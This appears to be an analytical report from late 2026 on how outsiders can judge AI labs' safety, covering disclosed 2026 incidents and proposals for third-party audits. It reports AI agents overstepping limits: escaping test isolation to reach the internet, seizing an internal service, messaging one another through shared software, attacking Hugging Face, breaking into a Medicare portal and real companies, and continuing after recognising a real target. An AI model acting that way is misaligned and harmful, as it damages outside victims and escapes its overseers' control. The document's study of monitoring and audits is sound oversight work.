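Each disclosure also showed outsiders something about how the lab normally worked. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times story, describes how OpenAI's executives handled the 2023 intrusion. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

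Outsiders learned from this that OpenAI would not disclose an intrusion just because research ideas had been stolen. They also learned that people inside the company had disagreed about security. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who worked on the safety of future systems, had written to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

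The attack on Hugging Face revealed much more about monitoring and escalation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off so that it could measure their full ability. It relied on an isolated environment to contain them. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw instances of this at around that time.
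- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an internal service to fail, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs.
- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. A day later agents were on the internet again.

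The monitoring worked in part, raising two alarms before the attack, but escalation worked less well. Responders knew by 27 June that agents were leaving one another messages through shared software, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know this or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting a result by unintended methods, which may have taught them to behave this way, and nobody could have learned this from OpenAI's public models.

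Outside researchers checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and the research organisation Redwood Research to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings came before that week, and the worst of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems came after it. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but the public relies mainly on OpenAI's word for what happened outside that week. The account is still fairly credible because so much of it is embarrassing to OpenAI.

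Anthropic's failure was simpler. Irregular supplied mock companies for Claude models to attack, and Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models broke into three real organisations and in one case got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

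Outsiders could now see that neither company had checked the isolation properly, and that Anthropic had not been monitoring the test logs in real time. The breaches were also so rare that a spot check would probably have missed them. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a breach. Someone who read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

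Anthropic considers the breaches closer to an operational mistake than a failure of alignment, because the models believed they were in a simulation. This explanation fits some runs better than others. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, continued after recognising that its target was real, although in some runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Google disclosed little about its monitoring, but its explanation for not announcing Gemini's breaches of three companies showed when it considers a breach worth making public. Gemini had guessed a password at one company and used exposed login details at the other two. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to announce the breaches because they caused no harm and the model stopped once it had evidence that the companies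 were real. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty exercise, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty has invited people to attack it. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but it hasn't named the companies or the version of Gemini, so outsiders can't check its claim that the breaches caused no harm.

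*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same faults caused the Gemini breaches and similar incidents at other labs. An outsider who counted these incidents as independent evidence about each lab would give one supplier's mistake too much weight. The labs still share the blame, since each could have checked whether its tests were connected to the internet.

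The Medicare breach showed that the problem also occurred outside hacking tests. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent an ordinary task, researching medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

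OpenAI was slow to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the company's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and another eight days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

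According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained publicly about OpenAI's delay and promised to investigate why government systems had missed the breach. His government was also partly responsible for the silence. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

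By then OpenAI had promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the longer limit had applied from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI sent the email. The public knows these dates because a senator requested the government's correspondence, which she could not have done if the victim had been a private company.

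### Why labs that investigate look worse

A failure enters a lab's public record only if someone detects it, traces it to the lab and discloses it. A clean record can therefore result from good safety practices, luck, poor detection or nondisclosure.

Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Google didn't notice until late July, and then chose not to publish. In mid-September it was still one of the only leading labs that had not disclosed a breach of this kind, so an outsider might have wrongly concluded that it isolated its tests better than OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did.

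Luck also affects whether a safety failure becomes visible. In the tests of both Gemini and Claude, a mock company happened to share its name with a real one. Another lab could have left its tests connected to the internet in the same way and had no breach because nobody had registered a business under the name it made up.

Suppose two labs' agents break into outside systems, and one victim in four notices and traces the attack. The first lab causes four breaches, searches all its records and reports every one. The second causes 12 but never searches its records, so the public hears about only three and the first lab looks worse. Of the four victims in 2026 whose experience is public (Hugging Face, the two organisations that Anthropic reached, and the Australian government), one noticed. The true share may be lower, because a breach is more likely to become public if the victim notices it.

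A lab that reports its failures also risks being investigated. Within about five weeks of OpenAI announcing its role in the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. Investigators have less to ask about if a lab has never searched its records. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that publishing only summaries can reduce the damage to a lab's reputation but can't remove the risk that regulators will object to what they learn. If outsiders judge labs by the number of failures they admit, labs have a reason not to look for any.

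This bias doesn't excuse the failures. OpenAI's missed warnings are good evidence that its escalation was poor in June and July 2026, however openly it described them later. But how a failure becomes public is separate evidence, and it can count in a lab's favour. Anthropic searched its records before any victim had complained, which a lab that wanted to avoid bad news would have been less likely to do. It also had some self-interested reasons, since reporters would soon have asked every lab the same question, and its post compares its conduct favourably with OpenAI's.

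OpenAI was faster to disclose its role to the victim that already knew about the incident. It published its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of finding the connection, when Hugging Face had already announced the attack and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. It took four weeks to write to the Australian government, which did not know that anything had happened. The number of incidents that staff had to review at once may explain part of this difference. Even so, OpenAI's quick response to Hugging Face is weak evidence of how it would treat a victim who had noticed nothing.

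### What this means for a lab without a product

SSI appears to have had no public failures of this kind. But it has no users who might notice strange behaviour and complain, as a user in India did with Microsoft's chatbot in 2022, so its clean record is weaker evidence than it would be at a company with millions of customers.

A lab with no product still faces this risk, because all the 2026 cases arose in testing or internal use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol" that OpenAI never intended to release. One of Anthropic's three breaches also involved an internal research model.

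Models may be more dangerous inside a lab than in a product. After the attack, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, and that its products' automated reviewer would have flagged many of the agents' actions. These are OpenAI's own measurements from one kind of test, but they suggest that customers get protections that a lab's own researchers may switch off, and a lab that has never had customers may not have built them.

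SSI's risk also depends on how capable its models are and how often it lets them act on their own, and neither is public. A small lab could have serious faults and still avoid a breach for a while. At the rate Anthropic found, a lab with the same faults that ran 1,000 similar tests would have about a 96% chance of no breach. If it ran 10,000, which a tenfold increase in compute might allow, the chance would fall to about 65%.

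If an SSI agent did break into another company, the victim might detect it without being able to tell where it came from. In 2026, for example, the registry that distributes Python software automatically removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded, but Anthropic still had to tell the registry's staff about the incident later. An outside testing firm might know more, but Irregular knew about the Gemini breaches for about seven weeks before the public did. If an agent broke only into SSI's own systems, there would be no outside victim to notify, so the public would probably hear about it only from SSI or one of its 50 or so employees.

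## Can outsiders check a lab's safety without learning its secrets?

Much of the best evidence of a lab's safety practices, such as red-teaming transcripts and lists of security weaknesses, would also help attackers and competitors. Labs therefore can't let outsiders check their safety just by publishing more, and few readers would have the expertise to interpret the records anyway.

A financial auditor examines a company's confidential records and publishes an opinion, which investors can use without seeing the records. In a third-party audit of an AI lab, an independent body with access to non-public information would similarly examine the lab's safety and security claims and publish its conclusions.

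### What would an auditor examine?

Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed proposal for such audits in January 2026. Some of them work at organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI models and could gain business from the proposal. Under the proposal, auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

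Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. A lab may have a well-guarded chatbot and an internal research model with wider permissions and weaker filters. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products in early 2026 would have missed the internal model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A lab may also change a filter a week after the test, or secure its public service but not the servers that hold its model weights.

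To find internal deployments, auditors would ask how the company divides its compute, since they might not otherwise hear of a large unannounced training run. A company that can't account for its compute may not fully understand what its staff are doing, or may be hiding something.

To check decision procedures, auditors would read release checklists, records of decisions and logs of problems staff reported to their managers. They would also interview staff to learn whether the company follows its written rules. An auditor with the records of Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board could have compared the date of the board's GPT-4 review with the start of the test in India.

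### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from a few weeks of testing to permanent supervision, so Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The dates and costs in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; written statements | Most of what the company states | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
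| 2. Moderate | Key systems in more depth; samples of training logs; compute and decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | The inner workings of all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
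| 4. Very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude after three weeks that there was no evidence a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could notice an obvious gap between the company's policy and its other documents, but not between its documents and what staff do.

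A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether it had followed its release rules. This could expose sloppy work or a company that reported only its best results, but probably not a secret training run.

Level 3 would catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. Level 4 is for such cases, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. It could rule out significant deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model without its safeguards. Even then, a company might evade it in a way nobody had thought of.

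Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all companies with frontier models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, level 1 was the highest level any company had tried. Their dates for the top two levels depended on large investments in the necessary technology beginning soon.

Some invented figures show how much the audit level matters for an outsider who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is careful. If 95% of careful labs and 70% of careless ones would pass a level 1 audit, a pass raises that chance to about 58%. If 90% of careful labs and 20% of careless ones would pass a level 2 audit, a pass raises it from 50% to about 82%.

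A level 1 audit might reveal more about SSI than about a large lab. Such an audit normally reveals little about a company as a whole, but Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company that does almost nothing besides develop the audited system. SSI reportedly has all its staff on a common project, so it may come close to fitting that description. The recommendation may not apply to SSI, though, because it covers only companies whose models are at most a year behind the best, and outsiders can't tell whether SSI's are.

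### What labs could disclose about internal deployments

Auditors need claims to check, and labs say little about how they use their own models. In April 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed 15 questions for developers to answer about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining its main computer systems, even if the public can use those models too. The table gives the 12 questions that bear most directly on safety practices. The researchers prioritized four of these because they thought the answers would be useful and would pose little burden or risk to the company.

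| Question for the lab | What the answer would help outsiders judge | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? | Whether the lab has a more dangerous model than the public knows | Yes |
| What tasks do the models perform? | Whether they could affect the training of later models | |
| How long do they work without human direction? | How far an accident could go before anyone intervened | |
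| What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Whether anyone would catch a harmful change | Yes |
| What safeguards are in place? | Whether the lab has prepared for misbehaviour | Yes |
| How has the lab tried to defeat its safeguards? | Whether they would hold up under attack | |
| How do the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them? | Whether the safeguards match the risk | |
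| Which uses does the lab forbid? | Whether it has considered threats such as a model changing its own weights | |
| What rules and reporting channels do staff have? | Whether staff can raise problems | |
| Which worrying behaviours does the lab watch for, and how will it respond? | Whether an alarm would lead to action | Yes |
| How does the lab review and update these practices? | Whether its rules keep up with its models | |
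| Who can use the models? | The risk from insiders, and how few people control a powerful system | |

The public wouldn't need to see every answer in full. Charnock and colleagues think labs can usually describe their alignment methods openly, because these seldom reveal a specific weakness. Details of filters and monitoring could go to auditors or regulators, with a summary for everyone else. Labs already publish some facts of this kind. Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its Claude Mythos Preview model before using it widely inside the company. Readers can judge whether a day was long enough, and the figure seems unlikely to help anyone trying to steal from the lab.

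Developers usually describe their safety tests in a document that accompanies a new model, so a lab that releases no models might never write one. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the lab significantly changes how it uses its models. SSI could follow that schedule without releasing a model.

The answers would still be self-reported, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify them without access to the models. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. But a written plan doesn't show how staff will respond to a real alarm. OpenAI's staff dismissed an alarm before the attack on Hugging Face.

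### What exists in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their companies' internal controls work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In the same agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they also agreed to set up those controls, a team to check them and an independent board committee to oversee them.

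The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose an audit it expects to pass. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public could learn that an audit had taken place without learning what it found.

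SSI did not sign the accord. Nvidia did, but its signature presumably doesn't commit the labs it invests in. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the controls cover the development of models as well as their deployment, so SSI could join without a product.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with continuing access to its systems and staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as committing to do this on its own, but as willing to take other steps to slow AI development only together with the rest of the industry. He calls OpenAI's evaluators only "somewhat embedded", which suggests that their access has limits.

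The company usually sets those limits. Brundage and colleagues found that labs typically grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that labs can influence what evaluators examine and publish. METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack, for example, covered only the week that OpenAI had asked it to study. SSI isn't publicly known to have invited outside evaluators, though no law prevents it from doing so.

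METR has had broader access elsewhere. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models for what Charnock and colleagues describe as the first cross-company assessment of risks from internal deployment. Competitors can therefore admit the same evaluator, though all four already sell or release models, and SSI did not take part.

The law does little to help outsiders check a lab like SSI. California's SB 53 doesn't directly require outside evaluation, even of the large developers that have to publish a safety policy. Illinois's SB 315 is due to require audits from 2028, but only for developers above a revenue threshold. Unless SSI's revenue passes that threshold by then, it could train a very powerful model without being subject to the audits.

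### Did Nvidia check SSI's safety?

A lab can sometimes show its work to an outside investor without publishing it. Nvidia invested in SSI after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", according to the companies' joint release. That access was presumably covered by a confidentiality agreement.

There is no public evidence that Nvidia examined safety. According to the release, the deal is meant to accelerate SSI's growth. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia also credited SSI with significant research milestones, but the release doesn't mention any.

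Nvidia may have asked about safety privately, since a serious accident could destroy the value of its investment. But it probably asked mainly whether the research would work and how many chips it would need. Even if its staff found a problem, Nvidia had no duty to tell the public, and it had a commercial reason to go ahead. Its access is good evidence that SSI has something impressive to show, but almost no evidence of how SSI tests or guards its models.

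SSI and Nvidia could make the access more informative without revealing the research. They could publish how long Nvidia's staff spent at SSI, whether they tested a model or only saw a presentation, and whether anyone with alignment expertise took part.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that offers shares to the public has to describe its risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI pointed out that the company's officers and directors would have to sign it and that four of the world's largest banks would underwrite the offering. A false statement is therefore riskier in the filing than in a blog post.

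Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, and the public version appeared on 26 October. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, risks take up 93 of its 335 pages. They include some unusual admissions about the company's safety practices:

- Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could undermine that work, and the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at hiding their aims, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports.
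- Models may also pass on flaws to their successors that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News.
- Whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call, and Anthropic can't guarantee that it will recognise every ability it should restrict. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that staff could disable safeguards by accident.
- Some abilities may come to light only after release, according to a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

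The filing also covers the breaches during Anthropic's hacking tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company now counted four models that had got into other organisations' systems, up from three in its July post. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

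Legal liability makes these specific facts more credible, but it adds less credibility to the general warnings. Investors are more likely to sue over a danger the company left out than over one it listed that never materialised, so lawyers have reason to list everything that might go wrong. A careless lab with good lawyers could include most of the same warnings as a careful one. A statement that safeguards may fail doesn't show how likely they are to fail or how well the company has tested them.

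Companies facing liability also vary in how much they write about risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI lab SpaceXAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks. The comparison is rough because SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, but Anthropic seems to have chosen to write more than it had to.

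Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic had been in its IPO filing. Mills called the warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings. thezvi thought the company had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else, which follows from its purpose of informing people who might lose money.

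Anthropic's share structure may be the most useful detail for judging how the company makes decisions. According to thezvi, a single share held collectively by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Outsiders can now see that the trust is a weaker check on the founders than its role in choosing directors suggests.

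SSI would have to produce a document like this only if it sold shares to the public, and it may not need to sell them for a long time because it has raised $8 billion from private investors.

### Payment, leaks and small staffs

If a lab chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A lab could also hire several auditors and publish only the best result. In the earlier example, a careless lab had a 20% chance of passing a level 2 audit. If it hired three auditors who reached their conclusions independently, it would have about a 49% chance of at least one pass. Outsiders who didn't know about the other audits would be 82% confident that a lab that published a pass was careful, when they should be only about 67% confident.

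Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, depend on more than one client and wait before taking a job at a lab they have audited. Standard contracts would make it harder for labs to shop around. At level 3, someone other than the lab would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These measures would reduce the conflict of interest, but until they exist, an outsider should ask who paid for an audit and whether the auditor was free to publish a bad result.

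Leaks are a more serious worry for a lab whose main asset is an idea. An auditor who works for several labs could carry information between them, and can't forget a training method. But companies considering a merger already manage this risk by letting a small team study the other side's secrets in a closed environment and keeping that team out of decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. Auditors at AI labs could work on the lab's premises, use monitored computers, or each see only part of its operations.

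Software may eventually let auditors test a model without seeing its weights, and without the lab seeing their tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

A lab can also begin with an audit that reveals little. At level 1, SSI would have to let auditors question its model and read some documents about its organisation, but it wouldn't need to explain how it trained the model. Level 2 would be harder to accept, because auditors would see training logs and some of the training data. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise a lab could hide poor practices by calling them trade secrets.

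The staff time an audit takes is a problem for small labs. If an audit took up half the time of five employees for three months, it would use 5% of a 50-person lab's working time during those months. At Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees according to thezvi, it would use about 0.05%. A small lab has fewer systems to examine, though, so its audit should take less time.

SSI could easily afford an audit. A level 1 audit would cost an estimated $600,000 at most, less than 0.01% of the $8 billion SSI has reportedly raised.
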